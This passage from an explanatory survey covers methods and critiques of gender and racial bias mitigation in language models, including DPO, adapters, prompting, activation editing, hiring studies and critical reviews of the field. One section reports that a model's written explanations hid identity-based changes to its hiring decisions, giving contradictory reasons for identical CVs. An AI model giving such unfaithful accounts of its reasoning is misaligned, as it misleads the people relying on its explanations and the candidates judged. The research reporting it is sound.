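At the start of training, the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the expression in the outer brackets is log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls if both answers become less probable but the probability of the rejected one drops by a larger factor.

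Using DPO against gender bias requires pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GenderAlign, a data set published in 2025, has about 8,000 short dialogues about gender, each with a chosen answer and a more biased, rejected one. Cheng and colleagues made their own pairs for the Chinese rewriting competition of 2025. The preferred answer was a person's unbiased rewriting of a sentence. GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning, or did both.

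With these pairs, the model's rewrites scored 0.286 for overlap with human rewrites on the validation data. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.248. DPO on BiasDPO, a more general set of pairs, scored 0.223, barely above the untrained model's 0.218. Some of the gain may come from imitating the annotators' style.

The choice of pairs also determines what counts as unbiased. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) used DPO on pairs from StereoSet. In one pair, the prompt is about a physicist getting ready for work. The preferred answer describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the rejected one describes an older white man with glasses. A model that fully learned this preference would describe every physicist as a woman, even though the prompt doesn't give the physicist's gender.

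### Training a model to ignore stereotypes

Preference pairs also tie the training to particular examples and wordings. In *Acmite* (October 2026), Lan, Cheng and colleagues proposed training on the stereotypes behind the examples. They used the large language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to extract 3,953 stereotypes, such as the belief that women lack technical competence, from two existing data sets. The same model wrote a fair counterpart for each, in this case that technical competence depends on a person's skills.

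During training, the model receives each task in three versions: alone, with a stereotype added, and with the fair counterpart added. This gives three sets of probabilities for the next word, p⁰, pˢ and pᶠ. Averaged over the words of the answer, the loss is

L = −log p⁰(y*) + λ₁ · D(pˢ ‖ p⁰) + λ₂ · D(pˢ ‖ pᶠ)

The first term trains the model to give a neutral answer, y*, which DeepSeek has checked for gender assumptions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The second term penalises the model if the stereotype changes its answer. For example, if the probabilities of "she" and "he" are both 0.5 without the stereotype, but 0.8 and 0.2 with it, D is about 0.19. The third term pulls the answer with the stereotype towards the answer with the fair counterpart. Lan and colleagues added it because the model's answer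 without any stereotype may itself be biased.

The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the model is in use, a program compares each input with the stored stereotypes and switches the adapter on only if the input's cosine similarity to one of them is at least 0.60.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 59.1 → 55.6 | 67.5 → 64.4 | 73.1 → 73.2 |
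| Qwen3 (4B) | 57.5 → 56.3 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 68.2 → 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63.4 → 59.4 | 70.7 → 68.1 | 75.5 → 74.3 |

The reductions are modest, and all three models still favour the stereotype in about two-thirds of the StereoSet items. Scores on other tasks fall only slightly, mainly because the adapter is usually off; the program switched it on for fewer than 1% of the arithmetic questions. With the adapter always on, Phi-4-mini scored 77.7% instead of 81.2% on arithmetic and 69.2% instead of 76.9% on physical common sense.

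Qwen3's results also show why one bias test isn't enough. Its bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions was almost 0 before any debiasing, yet it favoured the stereotype in most of the sentence pairs.

### Asking the model to be fair

Prompting takes the fewest resources of any form of mitigation, and Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt. They warned the model about bias, had it check its first answer for bias and answer again (a form of self-correction), had it rewrite the question without bias and answer the new version, or had it reason step by step while avoiding bias.

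They compared these prompts with four kinds of training, including DPO and the task vector method. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to be biased, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights: θ_new = θ − (θ_biased − θ). For three of their seven models, the table gives the percentage of answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions that they counted as unbiased. The questions cover many kinds of bias besides gender.

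| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.4 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Warning | 52.6 | 46.7 | 56.5 |
| Self-correction | 82.7 | 58.4 | 79.2 |
| Rewriting the question | 95.5 | 80.7 | 92.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 43.4 | not tested |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 64.6 | not tested |

Prompting scored better on average than training for every model tested with both. But the score counts an answer that goes against the stereotype as unbiased, although the right answer is "unknown". A model that always chose the woman when the stereotype favoured the man would score 100%. The comparison also puts training at a disadvantage, because DPO and the task vector were trained on StereoSet's sentences, which look quite unlike BBQ's questions.

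Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) were less optimistic in *Bias after Prompting*. They used WinoBias sentences to measure how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male, first from its next-word predictions and then with a multiple-choice prompt. In all four models, the two sets of occupation scores correlated at 0.94 or higher. Prompting could still reduce the bias without lowering the correlation, since halving every score would leave it at 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a plain question. But the model still associated the same jobs with the same gender, and none of the debiasing prompts the researchers tried reduced this consistently across models, tasks and groups.

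### Prompts in hiring tasks

Hiring is a harder test, because the model has to make a decision that could affect someone. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven models 120 real CVs from 24 fields and varied only the name or the pronouns after it. In separate conversations, they asked the models how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. The study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, so its models are old, with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 among the newest.

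Across all models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV, and most models rated them as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents on the dollar across all fields. The largest gap was Mistral's for consultants, where women got 89 cents for every dollar men got.

Gerszberg and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt: asking the model to explain its answer, and telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reduced bias consistently, and the second sometimes increased it. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by pronoun (p = 0.26), but with the diversity statement they did (p < 10⁻⁸⁶). Perhaps the mention of diversity worked as a request to favour some candidates.

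The study's bias score is a weak point. It is 1 minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders. With about 3,000 answers per gender, even a small gap can give a p-value near 0 and a score near 1. A prompt that reduced a large gap to a small one might hardly change the score, so the finding that the prompts didn't help is less informative than it seems.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured the gap itself on newer models. They used real CVs from information technology and four anti-bias instructions, one of which forbids discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In earlier studies with short, simple prompts, such instructions had removed nearly all bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for most of their models, then added details a real employer might include, such as a description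 of company culture from Meta's careers page.

The gaps returned, always favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. With Meta's description, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for women 3 to 10 percentage points more often than for men, depending on the instruction, and GPT-4o did so 4 to 8 points more often. When Karvonen and Marks also asked for brief reasoning and told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, GPT-4o accepted 34.7% of the women and 21.6% of the men under one of the instructions. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

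The models' explanations did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", writing that her experience in government and the military was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, giving as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

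### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative is to edit the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a text. The edit resembles the projection of word vectors, but it applies at every layer and to every word or piece of a word:

1. Run the model on made-up texts about men and about women, and average the activations for each gender.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the gender direction, u.
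3. Project both averages onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model is in use, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

If the average along u is 3 for men and 1 for women, then b is 2, and a CV at 2.8 moves to 2. Plain projection would move it to 0, which may be unlike the values the network normally processes. This may be why setting the direction to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for race at the same time.

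The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for women than for men, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means men had the higher rate.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | With Meta's description and edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
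| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The edit helped most where the gap was largest. It also worked on CVs, although the directions came from quite different texts. This suggests that the edit doesn't depend on one wording, whereas prompts seem to. For race, it worked even when the only clue was membership of a university's alumni network.

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, which mostly cancel out in the average. Employers also can't make this edit to a closed model such as Claude or GPT-4o.

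### Lost accuracy, overcorrection and displaced bias

The loss of accuracy varies widely between methods, and between models even with the same method. Karvonen and Marks's edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Lan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GenderAlign and found that its accuracy on BBQ fell from 75% to 35% on ambiguous questions and from 81% to 39% on the others. They were testing a rival to their own method, and more careful tuning might reduce the loss. BiasEdit, which edits selected weights, gave Phi-4-mini the best CrowS-Pairs score in their comparison, 53.3%. But the model then chose a meaningful sentence over a meaningless one only 75% of the time, down from 94%, which is the problem that Meade and colleagues had described.

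Mitigation can also change decisions for everyone. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, asking models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. The activation edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can't fully explain that rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. The new average is higher than any group's old rate, including the rate of about 59% for Black candidates, the group the model had favoured most.

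Some methods overcorrect. After training on GenderAlign, Llama's bias score on BBQ went from 1.6 to −1.8 for ambiguous questions and from 3.3 to −3.8 for unambiguous ones, so it leaned against the stereotypes slightly more than it had leaned towards them. In Meade and colleagues' tests of religious bias, SentenceDebias cut the share of CrowS-Pairs items in which GPT-2 favoured the stereotype from 63% to 35%, though there were only 105 items.

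The advantage for women in the hiring studies may also be overcorrection. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the models overcompensate when a question seems to invite bias. This is plausible because, in the OLMo studies, later training made the models write about women more often. But neither hiring study compared the same model before and after its developer's bias training, so the cause is still unknown. The subject has nevertheless become a political dispute.

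There is less evidence on whether mitigation moves bias to another group or task. In Mistral Small, under one instruction, the activation edit turned a gap of 14.4 points in favour of Black candidates into one of 3.2 points in favour of white candidates. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO training on one kind of bias tended to reduce others as well. Most studies could not have detected a shift between groups. Meade and colleagues, for example, tested each debiased model only for the kind of bias they had tried to remove, and Lan and colleagues tested only for gender.

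Different tasks can also need opposite corrections. Several of the models in Gerszberg and colleagues' study favoured women in hiring and men in pay, so a developer who checked only hiring decisions and pushed the model towards men could widen the pay gap. Most of these tests cover only men and women, but Gerszberg and colleagues also included candidates with "they/them" pronouns. The models generally rated these candidates as the most qualified, but Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 model offered them less pay than men.

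## What have critical surveys found wrong with this research?

Since 2020, several critical surveys have found that many papers on bias mitigation don't explain whom a lower bias score helps or how, though most papers assume that it helps someone.

### Motives and techniques

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in systems that process written text. They searched the ACL Anthology for the keywords "bias" or "fairness", then followed citations to find more. More than a third of the papers were about embeddings. For each paper, they recorded the harm given as a reason for the work and the harm the technique could measure or reduce. A paper can count in more than one row of the table, which leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks.

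| Harm | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations, such as a classifier reacting to the word "gay" | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

At least 26 of the 30 papers that cited harms involving jobs, loans and the like had no technique for measuring or reducing those harms. Many of these papers studied stereotypes and mentioned CV screening as a later consequence without measuring it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to do this. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, warned of bias in "real-world systems" but tested their method on analogies and word similarity.

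About a third of the papers (32%) had no apparent normative concern, meaning that their authors didn't appeal to any view of what is right or wrong. Often they wanted to improve a system's performance. Sixteen percent of the papers gave only vague motives or none. One, for instance, objected to systems that "discriminate" by demographic attributes but didn't explain what would count as discriminating.

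Papers also used the same term for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that an embedding misrepresented the people being written about by placing African American names near unpleasant words, or that a toxicity detector penalised writers by rating tweets in African-American English as more offensive. Papers on stereotyping were better grounded than most, since they often drew on psychology, as the Word Embedding Association Test does.

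### Does a vague motive make a technique useless?

A vague motive doesn't by itself make a technique useless. Zhao and colleagues nearly closed a coreference system's gender gap on WinoBias, and that result doesn't depend on what they wrote in their introduction. The 32% of papers without a normative concern aren't clearly at fault either. A translation system that renders a female doctor as male has made an error, and wanting fewer errors is reason enough to correct it.

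A study's motive determines which test would show that its technique works. If the aim is fairer hiring, a lower association score for an embedding is weak evidence, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable link between such scores and bias in applications. If researchers don't name their aim, they can choose whichever test is convenient, and readers can't tell whether it was the right one. Blodgett and colleagues' strongest evidence is therefore the gap between the 30 papers motivated by unfair allocation of resources or opportunities and the 4 that propose techniques to address it. Their count of papers with vague motives is weaker evidence, partly because it depends on how clear a motive has to be.

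Later hiring studies by Gerszberg and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks have narrowed the gap by measuring decisions directly. Most of the models they tested favoured women, which hardly anyone would have expected from a test for stereotypes about women and work.

### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. Base the work on research outside NLP about how language supports social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. A paper on stereotypes then doesn't need an imaginary hiring system to justify it.
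2. State which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, including the values behind that judgement.
3. Study how the people affected by a system use language and experience the technology, and question the power that technologists have over them. This includes asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

Blodgett and colleagues illustrated these points with African-American English. Several papers had shown that grammatical parsers and other tools work less well on it, and treated this as a gap in performance. Two papers on toxicity detectors also explained that platforms may remove harmless posts and that speakers may have to change how they write. But none of the papers discussed the long history of treating African-American English as bad English, which has put its speakers at a disadvantage in schools, housing and courts. Blodgett and colleagues argued that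 a toxicity detector that flags the dialect is wrong mainly because it continues that history.

They also retell a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. The team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and the employee asked about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". Measuring bias in the finished system would not reveal that decision or the reason for it.

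Following the second recommendation takes only a few paragraphs of a paper. The third requires working with a community, which can take months, and a researcher who does so still has no say over what a company builds.

### What papers mean by "gender"

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, examined whether papers on gender bias explain what they mean by gender. They read 126 papers collected in mid-2020, most of them from Blodgett and colleagues' list, and a random sample of 50 papers from 2020 and 2021. In both groups, about half of the papers never discussed what gender is and left readers to infer it from the methods.

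Where readers could infer a paper's model of gender, it was usually the "folk" model, in which there are two genders, the body determines which one a person has, and nobody can change theirs. Devinney and colleagues prefer the philosopher Judith Butler's view that people create gender through repeated acts, including how they speak, so it varies between cultures and can change during a person's life. The share of papers that considered only men and women fell from 93.6% in the first group to 82% in the second. The share that took account of transgender people rose from 1 of 126 papers to 7 of 50, although in many of the more inclusive papers, researchers still had trouble applying their ideas to data.

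The folk model affects details of the methods. Several papers calculate a word's gender using lists of words that are supposedly gendered by definition, including "uterus" and "ovarian cancer". Gender swapping also produces the sentence "he gave birth", which other papers call meaningless or biologically inaccurate. Devinney and colleagues point out that some trans men give birth, so the sentence is unusual but can be true. Swapping still produces it far too often.

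Researchers also keep using binary test sets because earlier work used them. One paper that Devinney and colleagues quote assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets". Anyone who wants to compare a new method with older ones has the same incentive.

Some of the obstacles to including non-binary people are real, however. Researchers who added singular "they" to their experiments found that models tended to process it as a plural, which made the results hard to compare with those for "he" and "she". In an earlier study of news articles, Devinney and colleagues themselves created a category for people who were neither men nor women, but it mostly contained groups of men and women together. They had to collect other texts to find enough non-binary people.

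### Four limitations, five years later

In 2021 Stańczak and Augenstein listed four limitations of research on gender bias. Most studies treated gender as binary, and most covered only English or another language with plenty of data. Developers released most new models without testing them for bias. The research methods relied on narrow definitions of bias and often had no standard baselines for comparison.

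Most of this research still treats gender as binary. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from the previous ten years, drawn from ACL's venues and three other conferences. Of the 151 that dealt with gender, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation. Gadhia and colleagues (2026) used two genders in their study of OLMo 3 because the US labour statistics do. *GKnow* (2026), a test set for separating stereotypes from facts about gender, also uses two, because most related work does and because the models rarely produce neutral pronouns. The paper acknowledges that this helps to erase non-binary people.

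There are more exceptions than in 2021. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) scores models on a range of pronouns, including newer ones, and *ProText* (2026) tests whether models misgender people in longer texts. But according to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), most papers on "gender bias" compare women with men, while papers on bias against transgender and non-binary people tend to carry a different label and be discussed separately.

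English still dominates, but less than before. 82.5% of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' first group dealt only with English, whereas 42% of the second group covered other languages. In their introduction to the 2022 GeBNLP workshop, Basta, Costa-jussà and colleagues mention papers on Inuktitut, Hindi, Marathi and Chinese. The choice of language can change the findings. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but favour men when writing media content in local languages.

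Peer review may be one reason that English remains the most studied language. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a model to find reviews of NLP papers that showed bias for or against the language studied. The model flagged 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language and 0.37% of reviews of papers on English. About 70% of the flagged reviews in the non-English group were negative, and the rest gave a paper credit for its choice of language. These figures are a model's predictions and cover NLP as a whole, but a gap of this size would give researchers a reason to work on English.

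It is unclear whether developers now test their models for bias before release. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested models already in use, including Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that bias was common but varied greatly between them. Stańczak and Augenstein objected to this kind of late discovery, but a test by outsiders doesn't show whether the developers had already run their own.

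Definitions of bias have improved little. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of their 189 papers (82%) didn't define bias in words. Of these, 61 gave examples and 94 gave only a formula or a score. Counting a formula as no definition is strict, since a formula can state exactly what a researcher measured, but it can't explain why the result matters. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, also describe definitions of bias as often under-specified or inconsistent. Baselines have improved more, because studies such as *BiasFreeBench* now run many methods on the same tests.

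Ghosh and Wilson add a fifth problem. Although 86% of the papers introduced a new debiasing method or test set, only 20 of the 189 explained how a developer could put the findings into practice. Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that researchers may talk to developers without writing about it.

### Why gender became the standard case

Gender appeared in 80% of the papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, and race or ethnicity in 30%. Race received even less attention in earlier work. For *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) searched the ACL Anthology for papers containing "race", "racial" or "racism" and found 165. They removed those that only mentioned race in passing, for instance as a subject for future work, which left 79. The largest group, 21 papers, was about abusive language. None of the 79 was about coreference or machine translation, although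 Blodgett and colleagues had found 20 papers on bias in coreference and 8 on bias in translation.

Research on bias has studied gender more than race partly because English marks gender often and race rarely. "He" and "she" are very common and differ in little except gender, so a researcher can swap them in a text, subtract one's vector from the other's, or compare a system's accuracy on each. Labour statistics also give the percentage of women in each occupation, which researchers can compare with a model's results. Nearly a fifth of the papers Ghosh and Wilson surveyed were about gender and occupations.

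No pronouns mark race the way "he" and "she" mark gender, so papers have to identify it by other means. In Field and colleagues' collection, 11 papers used lists of names, 10 used phrases such as "Black woman", and 9 used a set of tweets (or the model behind it) with labels inferred from US census categories. All three methods have problems. Many of the names come from a 1998 psychology study in which students judged whether a name was more likely to belong to a Black or a white American. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the training text. Racial categories also depend on who defines them. The US census treats "Hispanic" as an ethnicity, but surveys suggest that two-thirds of Hispanic people consider it part of their racial background.

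Gender is easy to measure largely because researchers reduce it to two values, and Devinney and colleagues object to this reduction.

According to Ghosh and Wilson, researchers most often explained their focus on gender by pointing to the large data sets with gender labels that already existed. Some also used gender as an example and left other kinds of bias for later, assuming their methods would carry over. That assumption can fail. When Meade and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection on BERT, the model's gender bias score fell but its racial bias score rose. A method built on two opposite groups also fits race only if one reduces race to Black and white.

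Convenience may not be the whole explanation. A shortage of data hasn't prevented all work on other groups. In 2024, for example, Ghosh studied caste in an image generator by examining the pictures it produced. Field and colleagues suggest that "interest convergence" could also play a part. The legal scholar Derrick Bell used this term for his theory that people in power act against racism only when doing so also serves their own interests. In research, it would favour work on surface-level biases over work that might seem controversial or force the field to change. But their examples come from diversity programmes in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, and don't show why NLP researchers chose their topics. The evidence for convenience is better because authors give it as their reason, though they would be unlikely to admit in print that they had avoided a controversial subject.

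### "Injustice" instead of "harm"

For *Moving beyond harm* (August 2025), Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner found 207 papers from 2022 in the ACL Anthology on discrimination by NLP systems and read a random sample of 50. Only 22 of the 50 explained, even once, why the behaviour they studied was wrong, and all but one had a technical solution or a way of measuring bias as their main contribution. Schulz and colleagues think the words "bias" and "harm" encourage this, and they propose making "injustice" the field's key notion.

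Their objection to "bias" is that it isn't a moral term. Finding a bias leaves open whether it wrongs anyone.

"Harm" has more moral content, but Schulz and colleagues argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for discrimination. It isn't sufficient because a falling coconut or a just punishment can harm someone without wronging them. To show that it isn't necessary, they discuss the Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. Even if this was good pay locally and the work did no psychological damage, Schulz and colleagues would still call the arrangement unjust because it takes advantage of inequalities left by colonial rule.

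They also argue that both words limit attention to what a system does to its user. Face recognition makes more errors on women of colour, and the usual remedy is to train it on more varied faces. But a more accurate system could do more damage if the police use it against a minority. A researcher who looks only for bias in the output would count the improved system as a success.

Schulz and colleagues take their definition of injustice from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. On her account, structural injustice occurs when social practices distort people's understanding of what is valuable or organise people in ways that are "unjust/harmful/wrong", for example by distributing resources unfairly. Schulz and colleagues add their own standard that all members of a democracy should have equal rights and opportunities to take part in it. They would keep "harm" as one of the reasons why discrimination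 is wrong.

The face recognition example is convincing, and no measure of bias in a system's output could address it. The case against the word "harm" is less convincing. Researchers who write about "harmful stereotypes" presumably mean wrongful harm, so the coconut example isn't an objection to their usage. The Kenyan example concerns how a company treats its workers, which one could call exploitation instead of discrimination. Haslanger's definition also contains the words "unjust" and "harmful", so it can't replace either of them without further explanation.

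The word "injustice" could also become as empty as the terms it replaces. Schulz and colleagues concede that injustice is just as hard to define as bias, but expect the difficulty to make researchers think harder. Their sample gives this only limited support. Papers about "fairness" justified their claims more often, but nearly all relied on mathematical definitions and ignored the social processes involved.

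*On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (Elsafoury and Abercrombie, 2023) traces the bias in language models to centuries of racism, sexism and homophobia. It calls the technical changes so far "cosmetic" and argues that only action on these social causes, with the help of social scientists, can solve the problem. The WinoBias result shows that a technical change can remove most of a particular gap while society stays the same, although the paper's argument may be true of discrimination as a whole.

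### How the field responded

Much of this criticism came from inside the field. Blodgett and colleagues presented their survey at ACL's main conference in 2020, and three of its four authors worked at Microsoft Research. At the 2025 GeBNLP workshop, Calado argued in *Some Myths About Bias* that methods based on word vectors treat bias as either present or absent, and treat the relation between genders as zero-sum and ideally symmetrical.

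The clearest change in practice came in 2020, when the organisers of the second GeBNLP workshop required every submission to include a bias statement explaining what harm the research addressed and who suffered it. Reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed these statements. The requirement is close to Blodgett and colleagues' second recommendation. Devinney and colleagues welcomed it but thought it would work best as part of the research culture rather than as a formality at submission.

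*Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025) describes a course that assigns the surveys by Blodgett and colleagues on bias, Field and colleagues on race, and Devinney and colleagues on gender.

Researchers cite the survey by Blodgett and colleagues far more often than they follow its advice. Ghosh and Wilson report that it received more than 1,400 citations in under five years, but only three papers in their collection defined bias with explicit reference to that advice. Most of the others that cited the survey cited it for the distinction between allocational and representational harms, which was already several years old. One paper in Schulz and colleagues' sample cites it to support the claim that biased word embeddings would cause both kinds of harm in later applications, and gives no further explanation. Blodgett and colleagues had criticised papers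 for making this kind of claim.

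## Is bias mitigation really less controversial than other critiques?

Critics have faulted bias mitigation mainly for achieving too little, and hardly anyone in NLP argues that researchers should stop doing it. Structural critiques, which concern who builds language technology, at what scale, and who is harmed by it, appear to meet more resistance. No published study seems to have measured this difference. A study could match debiasing papers with structural critiques from the same years and compare how reviewers, employers and other researchers treated them.

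The available evidence is indirect, consisting of opinion surveys, disputes over ethics review, sanctions by employers and published rebuttals. Bias mitigation has drawn rebuttals too, including *Lipstick on a Pig* and the survey by Blodgett and colleagues. These dispute whether the work succeeds or has clear aims, but both assume that reducing bias is worthwhile.

### What researchers say in surveys

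The most useful survey is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran in May and June 2022 and reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked researchers whether they agreed with 32 statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had co-written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years.

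That is about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified, and they weren't a random sample. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL's members, and China for 3% of respondents but 9% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were academics. Twitter was the most common way people heard about the survey (37%), and Michael and colleagues think this is probably one of the largest sources of bias.

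None of the 32 statements is about bias mitigation. Michael and colleagues looked for issues on which researchers disagreed in public, so the omission could mean that nobody was arguing about debiasing. But they also looked for issues on which people take the majority view for granted, and they chose the final list by voting among themselves. The omission is therefore only weak evidence about whether debiasing is controversial.

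The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with eight of the statements, leaving out those who took no side:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% |
| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 74% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% |
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 60% |
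| Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% |
| Predicting people's psychological characteristics is inherently unethical | 48% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% |

Most respondents agreed with the structural critics about scale, carbon and corporate influence. If these respondents are at all typical, any greater opposition to structural criticism than to debiasing can't be explained simply by most researchers rejecting it. Respondents still disagreed widely. For example, 78% of women but only 51% of men called the carbon footprint a major concern, and 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence.

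The last statement comes closest to bias mitigation. It reflects a public argument in 2020 about PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs of faces. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, nearly twice the real figure. A researcher who disagrees may still consider debiasing useful but think that it leaves the main problems unsolved. So most respondents seem to have shared the doubts of Blodgett and colleagues about purely technical solutions, without realising how common those doubts were. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

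ACL's ethics committee surveyed the association's members for about five weeks from mid-January 2022, according to ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022). *Yes, We Care!* (Fort and Couillault, 2016) describes the two earlier ethics surveys. In 2022, the committee asked whether conferences should be able to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds, whether some applications should be off limits to research, and who is accountable when someone misuses the technology. ACL published the questions alongside the report, and none of them was about bias mitigation.

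The committee presented its findings at ACL's 2023 conference. One finding, mentioned in ACL's *2023Q1 Reports* (2023), was a strong demand for education about ethics. The committee responded by running a tutorial, which about 20 people attended, according to ACL's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024). Perhaps the members who asked for education wanted it in another form, but people can also seem more committed in a survey than they are.

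*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) reports that bias was the concern named most often in the ethics statements of ACL papers from 2022 and 2023, although more than a third of the statements named no concern at all. Bias is a familiar topic, and researchers are evidently comfortable admitting that their systems may be biased, but the statements don't show how they would react to a demand to do something about it.

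### Disputes over ethics review

NLP conferences have had several disputes about ethics. In 2020 EMNLP reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, and *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) notes that ACL and its North American counterpart, NAACL, followed in 2021. That power was contentious from the start. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), prompted by a paper on predicting prison sentences, questions whether ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper and whether it has the resources.

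After the first year of ethics review at NAACL, the programme chairs called the process highly valuable but very difficult to carry out well. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (NAACL, 2021), they argue that a conference committee is not the best group to enforce ethical standards, and that most of the review should happen before authors submit a paper. Among other issues, they had to consider whether researchers who collected data from websites had followed the sites' terms of service. Benotti and Blackburn (2022) report in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* that the ethics committee at ACL's own 2021 conference accepted 28 papers on condition of changes and rejected none.

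Another dispute followed EMNLP 2023, where the ethics sections of some final papers contained statements that no reviewer had seen. Members of the public and of ACL's ethics committee considered this a misuse of the sections.

None of these disputes was about a debiasing method, which fits the claim that bias mitigation is less controversial. But known disputes aren't a representative sample. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's politics can give another reason for rejecting it, and nobody outside the process would find out.

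### The arguments of "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. The best-known case of an employer acting against a critic of language models began with this paper, which reported no new experiments. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru was then a co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team.

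Bender and colleagues' first argument concerns environmental harm. They cite an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person is responsible for in about 57 years. A single training run of a basic version of BERT took far less energy, about as much as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which is likely to be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

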